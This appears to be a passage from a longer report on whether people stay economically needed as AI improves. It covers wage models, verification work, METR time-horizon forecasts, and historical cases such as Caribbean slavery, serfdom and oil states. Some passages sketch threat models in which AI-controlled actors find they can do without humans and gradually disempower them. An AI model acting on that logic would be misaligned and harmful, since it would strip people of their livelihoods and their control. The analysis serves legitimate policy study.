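Because of comparative advantage, even an AI that does every job better than people can gain by trading with them. But this doesn't guarantee that people will keep their jobs. Farmers stopped using horses for ploughing even though horses still had a comparative advantage in it.

Suppose an AI running on one server can draft 20 contracts or answer 100 customer queries in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer 20 queries. If the person spends the hour answering queries, the server has 12 more minutes for contracts, enough to draft four, whereas the person could have drafted only one. If a contract sells for $10, the person's hour is worth up to $40 to the server's owner.

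But the owner can also rent another server. A server does in 12 minutes what the person does in an hour, so the owner won't pay more for that hour than 12 minutes of server time costs. While servers are scarce, each one earns $200 an hour from contracts and rents for about that much, so the most the owner will pay the person is $40 an hour. If servers become plentiful and the rent falls to $5 an hour, that maximum falls to $1, even though the person's comparative advantage hasn't changed.

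Competition would also push the price of a contract down to 25 cents, so the $1 wage would still buy four contracts. But people need food and housing more than contracts. If land and energy don't get cheaper along with computing, the person and the AI can both gain from trading while the person earns too little to live on.

### Could computing stay scarce?

Optimists about wages mostly expect computing to stay scarce. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that AI will always have more valuable things to do than some of the work people can do, because computing power is limited at any time. In the example, this is the world where a server earns $200 an hour. Smith accepts that while a shortage of chips makes human work more valuable, a shortage of energy could let AI firms outbid people for something they need to live. He suggests that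 governments could limit how much energy data centres use.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply the same principle to safety in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that AIs have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. This may well make conflict less likely, but the incentive is only as large as the gains from trade. An AI that gained a few cents from each hour of human work would lose very little by dealing with other AIs instead. In *How to Count AIs*, Salib, Goldstein and Yonathan Arbel argue that AIs running corporations will manage money and computing carefully because they need both for almost any goal. Such a manager would buy human work only when it was cheaper than the computing that could replace it.

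In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computing can do all economically valuable work. His model separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which growth can continue without. As computing power expands, all the bottleneck work is automated, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages end up equal to the value of the computing needed to reproduce what a worker does. Because computing keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't, labour's share of total income approaches zero.

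Smith and Restrepo broadly agree that the value of computing sets the wage. If computing is valuable enough, people in Restrepo's model can earn a good living. But they would not be indispensable, because the economy would grow almost as fast if they all stopped working. A high wage shows that an employer currently finds a person worth hiring, but not that the employer would lose much without them.

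Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic about wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, he argues that AI workers could multiply much faster than factories, power stations and other physical capital, leaving each worker, human or AI, with less equipment. In a standard model where capital earns 40% of income, the wage is proportional to (capital ÷ workers)^0.4. If AI multiplies the effective workforce by 100 while capital grows tenfold, the wage falls to 0.1^0.4, or about 40% of its old level. Better technology could offset this, but only by making the whole economy about 2.5 times as productive.

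One reply to Barnett is that people could ignore the AIs, go on trading with each other, and be no poorer than they are now. That is true only if they keep enough land, energy and machinery to run their own economy, so the reply depends on what people own rather than how useful they are.

### A smaller share can still mean a higher wage

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, show how much depends on whether AI needs people's help. They combine human cognitive work, H, with the work of AI into a total, S:

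S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight on human work, and ω measures how easily AI can replace it. The work requires both people and AI when ω is below zero, but AI can do everything alone when ω is between zero and one. If pay follows contribution, people's share of the income from cognitive work is βH^ω divided by (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω).

The table assumes that β is one half and that people and AI start out doing equal amounts of work, so each initially earns half the income. It shows what happens when AI work grows 100-fold and human work stays the same, with machines and buildings growing as fast as total cognitive work.

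| How AI relates to people | ω | People's share of cognitive income | Change in people's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | −1 | 99% | Nearly quadruples |
| AI can work alone, but the two differ | 0.5 | 9% | More than quintuples |
| AI replaces people one for one | 1 | 1% | None |

In the middle row, people's share of the total falls to 9%, but their pay still rises because the total has grown about 30-fold. An AI-controlled actor deciding whether it could do without these workers would care more about that share than about their pay, so their pay alone would make them look more secure than they are.

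Growiec and colleagues expect ω to rise above zero as AI improves, after a period in which some tasks still need people and others don't. In the long run, they expect nearly all income to go to the owners of physical capital such as computing hardware and robots. A shortage of robots might favour manual workers for a while, since AI may take longer to replace manual work than mental work.

### Checking what AI produces

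Checking AI's output is one of the more promising candidates for work that lasts. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap, the scarce thing will be people's capacity to verify it. They compare two costs. The cost of automating a task falls with better computing and more accumulated knowledge, while the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, because human time and experience limit it. This gives four kinds of work:

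| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Early AI products mostly belonged in the safe industrial zone, because users could judge a picture or a few lines of code in seconds. Longer projects are harder to check. Catalini and colleagues expect AI's capacity to do such work to grow faster than people's capacity to check it, which should make good checkers increasingly valuable. They picture firms in which people decide what they want, machines do the work, and people then check it and accept liability for it.

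However, a shortage of checkers doesn't mean that firms will hire them. Suppose a thorough check of an AI's work costs $200 a job, and one job in twenty contains an error that costs the firm $2,000 and other people $10,000. The check would save the firm an average of $100 a job, which is less than it costs, so the firm skips it. It would save the firm and everyone else a combined $600, but the firm has no reason to count other people's losses. Catalini and colleagues call this hidden harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, and want liability rules that make firms pay for it. Much of the demand for human checkers may therefore depend on the law.

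The supply of checkers could also shrink. People learn to spot a bad contract by drafting hundreds of ordinary ones, and firms that automate entry-level work stop training the experts they will need later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They hope AI-run simulations could give beginners the practice they no longer get at work. If that fails, the remaining experts might earn a lot for a while, but there would be fewer of them each year, and firms would have more reason to look for a substitute.

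The obvious substitute for a human checker is another AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that this produces false confidence, since AIs with similar blind spots will miss the same errors. Society has good reason to worry about that, but firms may use AI checkers anyway, because they need only a check that is good enough for its price. In some fields, machines already check better than people do. A proof checker can confirm a formal mathematical proof without anyone reading it, though someone still has to make sure the proof is of the intended theorem.

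So people will probably be needed longest to verify work where nobody can say in advance what a good result looks like. Recent tests support this. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

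### Data, customers and taxpayers

Experts can sell what they know as training data, but the sale may destroy the demand for their work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". Suppose a firm needs recorded decisions from only ten of a thousand tax advisers to train a system that replaces all of them. An adviser who refuses to sell loses the payment, and loses the job anyway if ten others accept. Each adviser therefore has a reason to sell, even though the sales put all thousand out of work. Experts can sell data for longer when it covers facts that keep changing, such as local prices or the condition of a machine, but only until sensors can collect the same data more cheaply.

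Firms could stop depending on households as customers if households lost the wages they spend, or if firms found other buyers. Firms already sell to each other, and a rapidly growing economy could devote much of its output to power stations, chips and robots for AI-run firms. Growiec and colleagues make the related point that profits going to an autonomous AI are as much out of reach for a country's residents as profits going to foreigners.

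A government can become less dependent on taxpayers even while they pay as much as ever. If labour earns 60% of national income and the state taxes those earnings at 25%, wage taxes bring in 15% of national income. If the economy then triples and labour's share falls to 20%, wage taxes raise the same amount of money, but that is only 5% of national income. Losing this revenue would once have been ruinous, but a government that could tax everything else could now manage without it.

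### AI can do more work, but payrolls have changed slowly

AI's capabilities are changing fastest. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. Models have improved a great deal since, so that score is a poor guide to what they can do now.

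Regular jobs involve more context than freelance projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that AI had failed every task when their colleague Anson Ho tried to automate his own job at Epoch AI. They tested newer models on a wider set of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and the best model scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

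Employment seems to have changed much more slowly than test scores, though studies disagree about AI's effect on it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews several of them. Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers adopted chatbots quickly, but that the chatbots had small effects on earnings and hours in their first years. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that AI adoption reduced employment in local US labour markets, while Albanesi and colleagues found that European occupations more exposed to AI had gained jobs before generative AI arrived. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study of European regions by Minniti and colleagues, which found that AI development lowers labour's share of income.

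If employment changes slowly, people may still be hard to replace, or employers may just not have replaced them yet. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, distinguishes the share of tasks that AI could do from the share that firms give it. In Song's model, firms have reason to adopt AI faster once the full cost of replacing a worker, including integration and monitoring, falls to the worker's wage. Song's conclusions about profit assume that only human labour creates new value, which most economists reject, but the distinction between potential and actual use doesn't depend on that assumption. Employment could stay stable for years and then fall rapidly, so a stable period is only modest evidence that people will remain indispensable.

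### Were month-long tasks really seven years away?

Drago and Laine's plan depends on people staying useful long enough to acquire ownership and political protection. In 2025 they used METR's data to estimate that AI would take almost seven years, until early 2032, to handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability, and almost nine years to handle year-long ones. They acknowledged that a breakthrough could speed this up.

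METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines that length as the time a human expert takes. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, AI would reach a work month of 167 hours, about two doublings longer, in mid-2027.

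That date is presumably for METR's usual 50% success rate, a lower bar than the 80% Drago and Laine used. Even so, their estimate looks much too slow for this kind of task. There was a warning at the time in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that fitting the trend only to 2024 and 2025 moved the projected date for month-long tasks at 50% reliability about two and a half years earlier.

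Other informed forecasters have also been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, she had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that these forecasts already felt much too conservative. A horizon of one work week would be near the top of the range she predicted.

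Errors in METR's measurements probably don't justify keeping the seven-year estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that amounts to about four months of progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger experts for harder tasks, which might affect the trend.

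Successive doublings may also differ in difficulty, even if the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So extrapolating to tasks much longer than those METR has measured is risky.

The more serious challenge comes from work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with OpenAI and Google figures on how their own staff use AI. For September 2026, Naam's reconstruction of METR's measure gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. Part of the gap arises because the reconstruction covers stronger models than the companies' figures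 do, but the gap is still 33-fold when the models are the same.

The dates for month-long tasks at 80% success depend heavily on which figure is the right starting point:

| Horizon in September 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 26.7 hours (METR-style tasks) | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| 12 minutes (work inside OpenAI) | Mid-2029 | Spring 2032 |

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. The bottom right figure is close to Drago and Laine's date, although they were forecasting performance on METR's cleaner tasks. Naam thinks the internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than METR's trend implies, so even 2032 could be too early. But the internal figures may include requests that nobody could have fulfilled, and they are weak evidence about Anthropic's models.

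METR doesn't think that an eight-hour horizon means AI can do any eight-hour job. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It measures how long the tasks take people who are new to the project, who are more like freelancers than experienced staff. Drago and Laine expected AI to take longer to automate vague tasks that require a lot of context, and this part of their forecast has been accurate so far. People may stay indispensable for several more years in such work, but probably for fewer in work that is easy to specify and score.

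### Policies to keep people useful

Tools that make workers more productive can create a real need for people, because employers gain from hiring them even if no law requires it. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

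Better AI made these people nearly twice as productive, so an employer with a fixed amount of such work needs 45% fewer hours of it. Employment stays level only if lower costs lead customers to order about 80% more, as canals once led people to ship more goods and use more horses. People stay indispensable only as long as a person with an AI does better than the AI alone, no matter how much one generation of AI improves on the last.

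Drago and Laine worry that such tools could favour the most talented. But in the studies Ruan reviews, AI helped weaker writers and less experienced customer support staff the most, at least on short, well-defined tasks. That is good for equality, but it also makes one worker easier to swap for another, so an employer loses less when any of them leaves.

Developers also have a financial reason to build systems that replace workers rather than assist them. A tool that makes a $60,000 worker 20% more productive is worth up to $12,000 a year to an employer, while a system that does the whole job is worth up to $60,000. Governments could subsidize the less profitable kind of tool, but the need for workers it created would then depend partly on the subsidy.

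Payment for data can reflect a real need or a legal claim. A company that buys this week's prices from a shopkeeper will need the shopkeeper again next week. But an AI company that has already copied a writer's text loses nothing by withholding royalties unless a court intervenes, so the writer has only a legal claim. Royalties may well be fair, but they don't make the writer harder to replace. Collective sales could limit the Codifier's Curse by stopping ten tax advisers from selling out the other 990. That would work only if the profession could prevent members from selling on their own, which probably also requires a law.

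Where the law requires a human in a role, people depend on a legal claim from the start. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, already requires company directors to be human, and *How to Count AIs* proposes requiring every AI-run corporation to have identifiable human owners. The ownership rule would give courts someone to hold responsible, but it would need very few people. One wealthy investor could own thousands of such corporations without working for any of them, and someone seeking damages could recover little from an owner with no savings.

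A law could protect more people by requiring a qualified human to approve each medical diagnosis or loan, but the cost of obeying it would become more conspicuous as AI improved. If the AI's part of a decision costs $50 and the human approval another $50, the law doubles the price. If the AI's part falls to $1, the approval accounts for 98% of the price, and firms and customers have a reason to lobby against the law. Whether it survives then depends largely on whether the reviewers catch mistakes that the AI misses. Firms might keep some reviewers who do, even after a repeal, but those who only sign forms will keep their jobs only as long as they have enough political support to defend the law.

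## Have people who were needed been treated well?

Unlike vicuñas and farm horses, people can bargain, refuse to work and organise, so being needed might protect them much better than it has protected animals. Some historical cases test this. Employers have often needed workers who were barred from bargaining, refusing work or organising, and some rulers have stopped needing people who could still do these things.

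### Sugar estates with cheap replacements

Enslaved people on Caribbean sugar estates are the closest human parallel to animals kept for revenue. Owners could buy, sell and inherit them, and could not make sugar without them. Yet in the British sugar colonies deaths generally exceeded births, and planters made up the difference with captives from Africa. In *Doctors and Slaves*, Sheridan (1985) writes that the low price of those captives was probably the main reason deaths exceeded births. Most planters thought it cheaper to buy an adult than to raise a child to working age, so they bought more men than women and did little for mothers and infants. About one in three new arrivals died within three years, according to Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy*.

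The United States received about 6% of the Africans taken to the Americas, but by 1825 it held about a quarter of the enslaved population there. The British West Indies received 17% and held about 10%. The cheapness of replacing enslaved workers who died doesn't explain the whole gap, because growing sugar was also deadlier than growing cotton or tobacco.

Treatment seems to have improved as prices rose. The history website History in Focus reports that planters responded by spending more on food, housing and medical care. In Jamaica, deaths exceeded births by 3.6% of the enslaved population per year in the early 1700s, but by only 2.0% at the end of the century. Sheridan (1983) attributes this decline partly to better living conditions.

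Planters were reluctant to spare anyone who could cut cane. In 1805 the ten Jamaican properties of John Tharp had 51 enslaved medical attendants, and his executors' inventory listed only seven of them as able or healthy. The attendants' average value was £68, compared with £98 for everyone enslaved on the properties. Tharp's estates had a large hospital, staffed mostly by people too ill or old for the fields.

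### After the slave trade ended

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, so planters who wanted workers twenty years later had to raise them. Some paid midwives and mothers for each baby that survived its first weeks. A Jamaican law had already excused women with six living children from field work. If being valuable protects people, survival among enslaved people should have improved after 1807.

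Being needed appears not to have protected enslaved people in the British Caribbean. *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* (Higman 1986) reports that their number fell from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834, with Barbados the main exception among the sugar colonies. In Jamaica, yearly deaths rose from 24 per thousand in 1817–20 to 28 per thousand in 1829–32.

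These totals are misleading because they include the last people brought from Africa, who were growing old. *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* (Ward, 2022) used the island's slave registers to separate them from people born in Jamaica. The Jamaican-born were having enough children to replace themselves by the late 1820s, and infants and young children survived considerably more often than before. *The amelioration of British West Indian slavery* (Ward, 2018) also found that the average height of Jamaican-born adults rose between 1788 and 1838, which suggests better food or less illness in childhood. Ward attributes the improvement to deliberate policy by slaveholders.

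Enslaved adults didn't necessarily benefit when they became harder to replace. Joseph Foster Barham, who owned the Mesopotamia estate in Jamaica, opposed the slave trade and in 1792 stopped buying people newly arrived from Africa. He offered mothers cattle for raising children. But with fewer men to send into the cane fields, the estate sent more women. *Surviving slavery* (Forster and Smith, 2011) followed 1,099 people enslaved there and estimated that constant field work shortened survival by about 30%. Women who arrived after 1792 had a 55–75% higher risk of death than those who arrived earlier, according to Brasenose College's *Research Sketch*. The study found no such increase for men. Other changes on the estate may have contributed, and one estate can't represent all of Jamaica.

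Both findings can be true, because children became more valuable to owners once they were the only source of future workers, but a woman already on the estate was worth more in the field than raising children. The lawyer and abolitionist James Stephen predicted something similar. He argued that raising more children would require planters to reduce women's work and spend more on food, and that they would not give up present profits for later gains.

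Slave prices in different colonies give another rough test. Friedman (1982), in *The Heights of Slaves in Trinidad*, notes that a field worker in Trinidad cost 64% more than one in Jamaica between 1822 and 1830. Yet the death rates Sheridan reports for the two colonies in the mid-1820s were almost the same, at around 25 per thousand. A larger share of people in Trinidad were born in Africa, and they tended to die younger, so people in Trinidad may have been treated somewhat better than the death rates suggest. But the rates give no sign that a much higher price made people much safer.

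### Enslaved people's bargaining power

Enslaved people could withhold some of what planters needed from them. The Jamaican planter John Baillie offered mothers two dollars to wean a baby within a year, and from 1808 to 1832 nobody accepted. Long breastfeeding delayed the next pregnancy, and nursing mothers got lighter work. The historian Lucille Mair, quoted by Sheridan, concludes that a woman could "hold the estate to ransom" by refusing to work or have children.

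It's hard to tell how much of the low birth rate was due to women refusing to have children, partly because planters had an obvious motive to blame them. *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834* (Morgan, 2006) puts more weight on poor diet and the harshness of sugar work. About a third of enslaved women in the British Caribbean were childless at emancipation, compared with 10% in the United States.

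Enslaved people's economic value did not bring them freedom. In December 1831, those in western Jamaica rebelled, organising through the network of Baptist congregations. They damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates, and colonial forces reportedly killed around 500 people. Ward credits the revolt and a decades-long British campaign with leading Parliament to vote for abolition in 1833.

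*The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (2022) records that Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 freed more than 800,000 people across the empire and set aside £20 million for their owners, about £25 for each person freed. The freed people received nothing and had to serve four to six more years as "apprentices", according to Recovered Histories' *Abolition and Emancipation*. Officials based the payments on recent sale prices, so it cost more to free people who were more valuable. In the United States, where nobody bought the owners out, enslaved people were worth more than ever in 1860, and the southern states went to war to keep them enslaved.

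### Scarce workers after the Black Death

The plague that reached western Europe in 1347 killed a third or more of the population in many regions. It left land and buildings intact, so workers became scarce. The English Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but employers broke the law to get workers. By the mid-1400s a labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as before the plague, and by 1500 serfdom had mostly disappeared from England.

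Some workers gained much less, although employers needed them too. *The Wages of Women in England* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2015) found that women servants on yearly contracts missed out on this "golden age". The law could force unmarried women into service, and a servant who had agreed to stay for a year could not easily leave when a neighbour offered more.

In much of eastern Europe, lords responded to scarce labour by tying peasants to the land. A Polish statute of 1520 required peasants to do at least one day of unpaid work a week, and many lords later demanded three or more. Russia's law code of 1649 allowed lords to reclaim runaway serfs no matter how long ago they had fled.

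Serfdom in eastern Europe tightened mostly a century or more after the plague, when grain exports to the west had also made forced labour more profitable. The contrast between east and west therefore can't be attributed to the plague alone, but it still shows that scarce workers don't always become freer.

The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that population changes couldn't explain why peasants fared better in western Europe than in the east, and that the outcome depended on which side was better organised. Western villages had spent centuries fighting their lords over rents and common land. In the east, lords had directed much of the settlement, and Brenner thought villages there were less able to resist. M. M. Postan and John Hatcher replied that they had never claimed population was the only cause. Heide Wunder objected that villages in eastern Germany had strong institutions of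 their own. Her objection weakens Brenner's explanation of why eastern peasants lost, but not the point that scarcity wasn't enough for them to win.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) offers a model in which scarcity can lead to either result. A worker accepts any offer worth at least

**ū − g**

where ū is what the worker could get elsewhere and g is how much worse the employer can make refusal, for instance by hunting down runaways. Coercion lets the employer pay less. Because the employer pays only when the work succeeds, this saving is larger when the worker is working hard.

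When workers are scarce, what they produce sells for more, so employers want more effort from each worker and gain more from coercion. But scarcity also improves what workers could get elsewhere, because other employers are short of workers too. This makes effort more expensive, so employers settle for less of it and gain less from coercion. Whether workers end up freer depends on which effect is stronger.

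A peasant who could reach a town or a rival lord had a better outside option (a higher ū). Western Europe had more towns, and its lords competed for tenants despite laws against it. Lords in eastern Europe were more successful at getting the state to return peasants who fled. On a sugar estate ū was close to zero, so when labour became scarcer in 1807, the owners had little reason to offer freedom or wages.

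### States that live on oil

Oil states are the opposite case, where rulers don't need most people's work. According to the resource curse theory, a government funded by oil neglects its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI income to have the same effect.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. Ross suggested that low taxes give people less cause to demand a say, and that oil money pays for patronage and police. He also suggested that oil can make a country rich without the schooling and skilled jobs that help people to organise.

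But many oil states were autocracies before they had any oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, in some cases as far back as 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil or minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil. Before that, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, so many of these governments were not yet living mainly on oil money. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves only a few decades of evidence.

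These studies measure democracy, but people without a vote can still live well. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their governments provide citizens with free health care and schooling and employ many of them, so *Position* is wrong to claim that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. Equatorial Guinea fits the theory much better. Oil made it one of the richest countries in Africa per head for a time, but most of its people stayed poor.

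Gulf rulers may pay their citizens partly because they fear them. In early 2011, uprisings were spreading through the region and Saudi citizens had become more likely to revolt. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on wages, housing and other benefits, even though its citizens hadn't become more productive.

The Gulf states often treat the people whose work they need worse than those who live comfortably without their labour being needed. Migrants make up nearly nine tenths of Qatar's population and do most of the work. Under the traditional sponsorship system, known as *kafala*, a worker's right to stay depended on one employer, who could block a move to another job. Qatar has since relaxed these rules, but migrants still have far fewer rights than citizens, and many do not live comfortably. Citizenship and the ability to cause trouble explain this difference in treatment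 better than economic usefulness does.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When it found its first large oil field in 1969, it had a long-established parliament, strong unions and a capable civil service. It has since saved much of the oil income in a public fund now worth roughly $2 trillion. This shows that people who control their government before the money arrives can keep control afterwards. Norway is weaker evidence about a state that doesn't need its people, because it still taxes wages heavily and relies on its workers for almost everything except the oil money.

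### Aristocrats who were no longer needed

People can lose influence and still live comfortably. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed the example of English aristocrats with the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2025. Before the Industrial Revolution, they owned most of the land and had the best political connections, but they largely missed out on the new industrial wealth. Duvenaud thinks they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, while the country became much richer. He takes this as a warning that owning everything at the start doesn't guarantee a good share later.

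An optimist could draw the opposite lesson from the aristocracy's decline, since most people would happily accept declining slowly while living in a country house. Some aristocratic families profited from industry because they owned coal seams or the land under growing cities.

But British aristocrats had a lot of protection. Courts enforced their titles to land. They dominated Parliament for much of the 1800s, and the House of Lords could block most laws until 1911, so they helped write the laws that governed their decline. The new industrialists also depended on secure property, and many wanted to marry into titled families rather than ruin them. When revolutionaries took over the state in France in the 1790s and in Russia in 1917, many nobles lost their land and some were killed.

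Duvenaud accepts that people might similarly keep "some small rent forever". He expects the danger later, after the machine economy has doubled many times and land or energy has become scarce. Whoever was running the economy could then see a family's acre as a criminal waste. British aristocrats didn't face quite the same problem, because the people who replaced them in power needed only a little more room than the aristocrats did.

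### Withholding, leaving and acting together

Being useful helped people most when they could also withhold what they provided, leave for something better and act together. A simple bargaining example shows why each matters. Suppose a worker could earn b elsewhere, losing the worker would cost the employer c, and they split the difference equally. The wage is then

**w = (b + c) / 2**

Suppose 1,000 workers could each earn $10 a day elsewhere. If one leaves, colleagues can cover most of the work, so the employer loses $20 a day. If they all leave together, production stops and the employer loses $100 a day per worker.

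| Situation | Worker's alternative (b) | Employer's loss per worker (c) | Daily wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers bargain separately | $10 | $20 | $15 |
| Workers bargain together | $10 | $100 | $55 |
| AI can replace any number of them for $12 each | $10 | $12 | $11 |
| AI costs $8, and workers can leave | $10 | $8 | No deal |
| AI costs $8, and workers have almost nowhere to go | $2 | $8 | $5 |

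Workers normally gain power by acting together because an employer can replace one worker much more easily than all of them. British workers lacked this power during the early Industrial Revolution, and Parliament banned unions from 1799 to 1824. *Position* notes that real wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose rapidly, and it attributes the similar fate of hand-weavers to weak bargaining power. Rapid population growth and wartime food prices probably held real wages down too.

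AI threatens even well-organised workers, because software that can replace one of them can often be copied to replace the rest. A union of 1,000 people then has little more bargaining power over pay than one person. Its members could still vote, protest or block roads, but those actions rely on political power rather than their economic usefulness.

Duvenaud fears that governments would take away that power too. He argues that states can tolerate some civil disobedience when most people have jobs to go to, but not when a third or more of the population has all day to protest. States have also had to let people move about freely so that they could work, and they would no longer have that reason. He adds that people might find it harder to stay united, because if everyone lived on payments from a fixed budget, each group could get more only by arguing that another deserved less. He concedes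 that groups could instead press together for a bigger budget, as unions do for a bigger wage bill.

Refusing to cooperate would work against an AI-controlled actor for as long as it needed something that only willing people could provide. Expert judgement is one example, because a threatened expert can give bad advice that is hard to detect.

Workers can leave only if they have somewhere to go. After full emancipation in 1838, many Jamaicans left the estates to farm their own small plots. Barbados, which had about seven times as many enslaved people per square kilometre as Jamaica in 1834, had hardly any spare land, and most people had to go on working for the planters. Even where workers could leave, planters looked for substitutes. Trinidad and British Guiana brought in indentured workers, bound by contract for years at a time, and relied on them until the First World War.

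Competition between AI firms would give people somewhere to go only if the firms wanted people. A worker can use one employer's offer to bargain with another when both are short of staff, but not when both prefer software. In that case, people could leave only if they had the means to support themselves and an AI-controlled actor couldn't easily take those means away.

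## Would ownership, legal protection or moral concern protect people better than usefulness?

People who no longer earn wages can still live on what they own, what the law guarantees them or what others choose to give them. Conservationists have long relied on law and moral concern to protect animals and have recently begun to experiment with ownership.

### Money that belongs to gorillas

Jonathan Ledgard's *Interspecies Money* proposes giving wild animals their own money. A new central bank would issue a digital currency, and each animal or group would hold some of it through an online identity. Software and human trustees would work out what the animals need and pay local people to provide it. An animal's money would first pay for recording its condition, because without records nobody could tell whether it had received the other services.

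Ledgard's scheme reverses the usual arrangement in commodified conservation. A village that shears vicuñas owns the money from the fibre and decides how much of it to spend on the animals. Under the scheme, the animal owns the money, and people earn some of it by doing something useful for the animal.

But somebody has to supply the money. Ledgard cites an estimate that a living African forest elephant provides natural services worth $1.75 million, compared with $40,000 for its tusks, yet he accepts that economic arguments alone can't justify protecting species. The case rests on ethical and aesthetic value, so the animals would depend on donors and governments that already cared about them.

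*Empowering Wildlife Guardians* (2023) describes an early trial in South Africa's Welgevonden Game Reserve. For ten months, software searched camera-trap pictures for 12 species. Each species had an account holding £100, and every sighting was supposed to move 10p to an account for the animals' guardian. The accounts were PayPal test accounts, so no real money changed hands.

Real payments began in Rwanda in August 2024. Tehanu, a company that Ledgard founded, worked with the Rwandan government and a family of mountain gorillas called the Kwitonda group. Adastra's *Gorillas with Digital Wallets?* (2025) gives the number of gorillas as 19, plus three born during the pilot. Callesen (2026), in *What gorillas with digital wallets can teach us about financing nature*, explains how it worked:

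1. The system identified each gorilla by its nose print, using 73 camera traps and rangers' past observations, and linked it to a digital wallet containing Rwandan francs.
2. A language model trained on several hundred ecological studies suggested what the gorillas needed most, such as snare removal or access to a vet.
3. A ranger did one of these jobs and logged it.
4. A human trustee reviewed the record and approved a payment to the ranger's mobile phone account.

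The pilot shows that the payment system can work, but Callesen reports no measured effect on the gorillas. Rangers were removing snares from the park long before the pilot, which had no comparison group to show whether the payments made them remove more. Paying for each snare could even tempt someone to set snares and collect the payment for finding them.

The gorillas didn't bring in new money either. ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts* reports that their funds came from existing conservation budgets. Tehanu values each gorilla at about $3.55 million, and Rwanda's 440 or so at $1.55 billion, but that estimate includes things like aesthetic value, which nobody is paying into the wallets for.

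An animal with enough savings in its wallet could keep paying its guards when tourism revenue falls. During the pandemic, visitor numbers fell by 70% and Rwanda's scheme for sharing 10% of park revenue with local communities had little to share, according to BIOFIN. To provide those savings, donors would have to give a large sum in advance instead of topping up the account each year.

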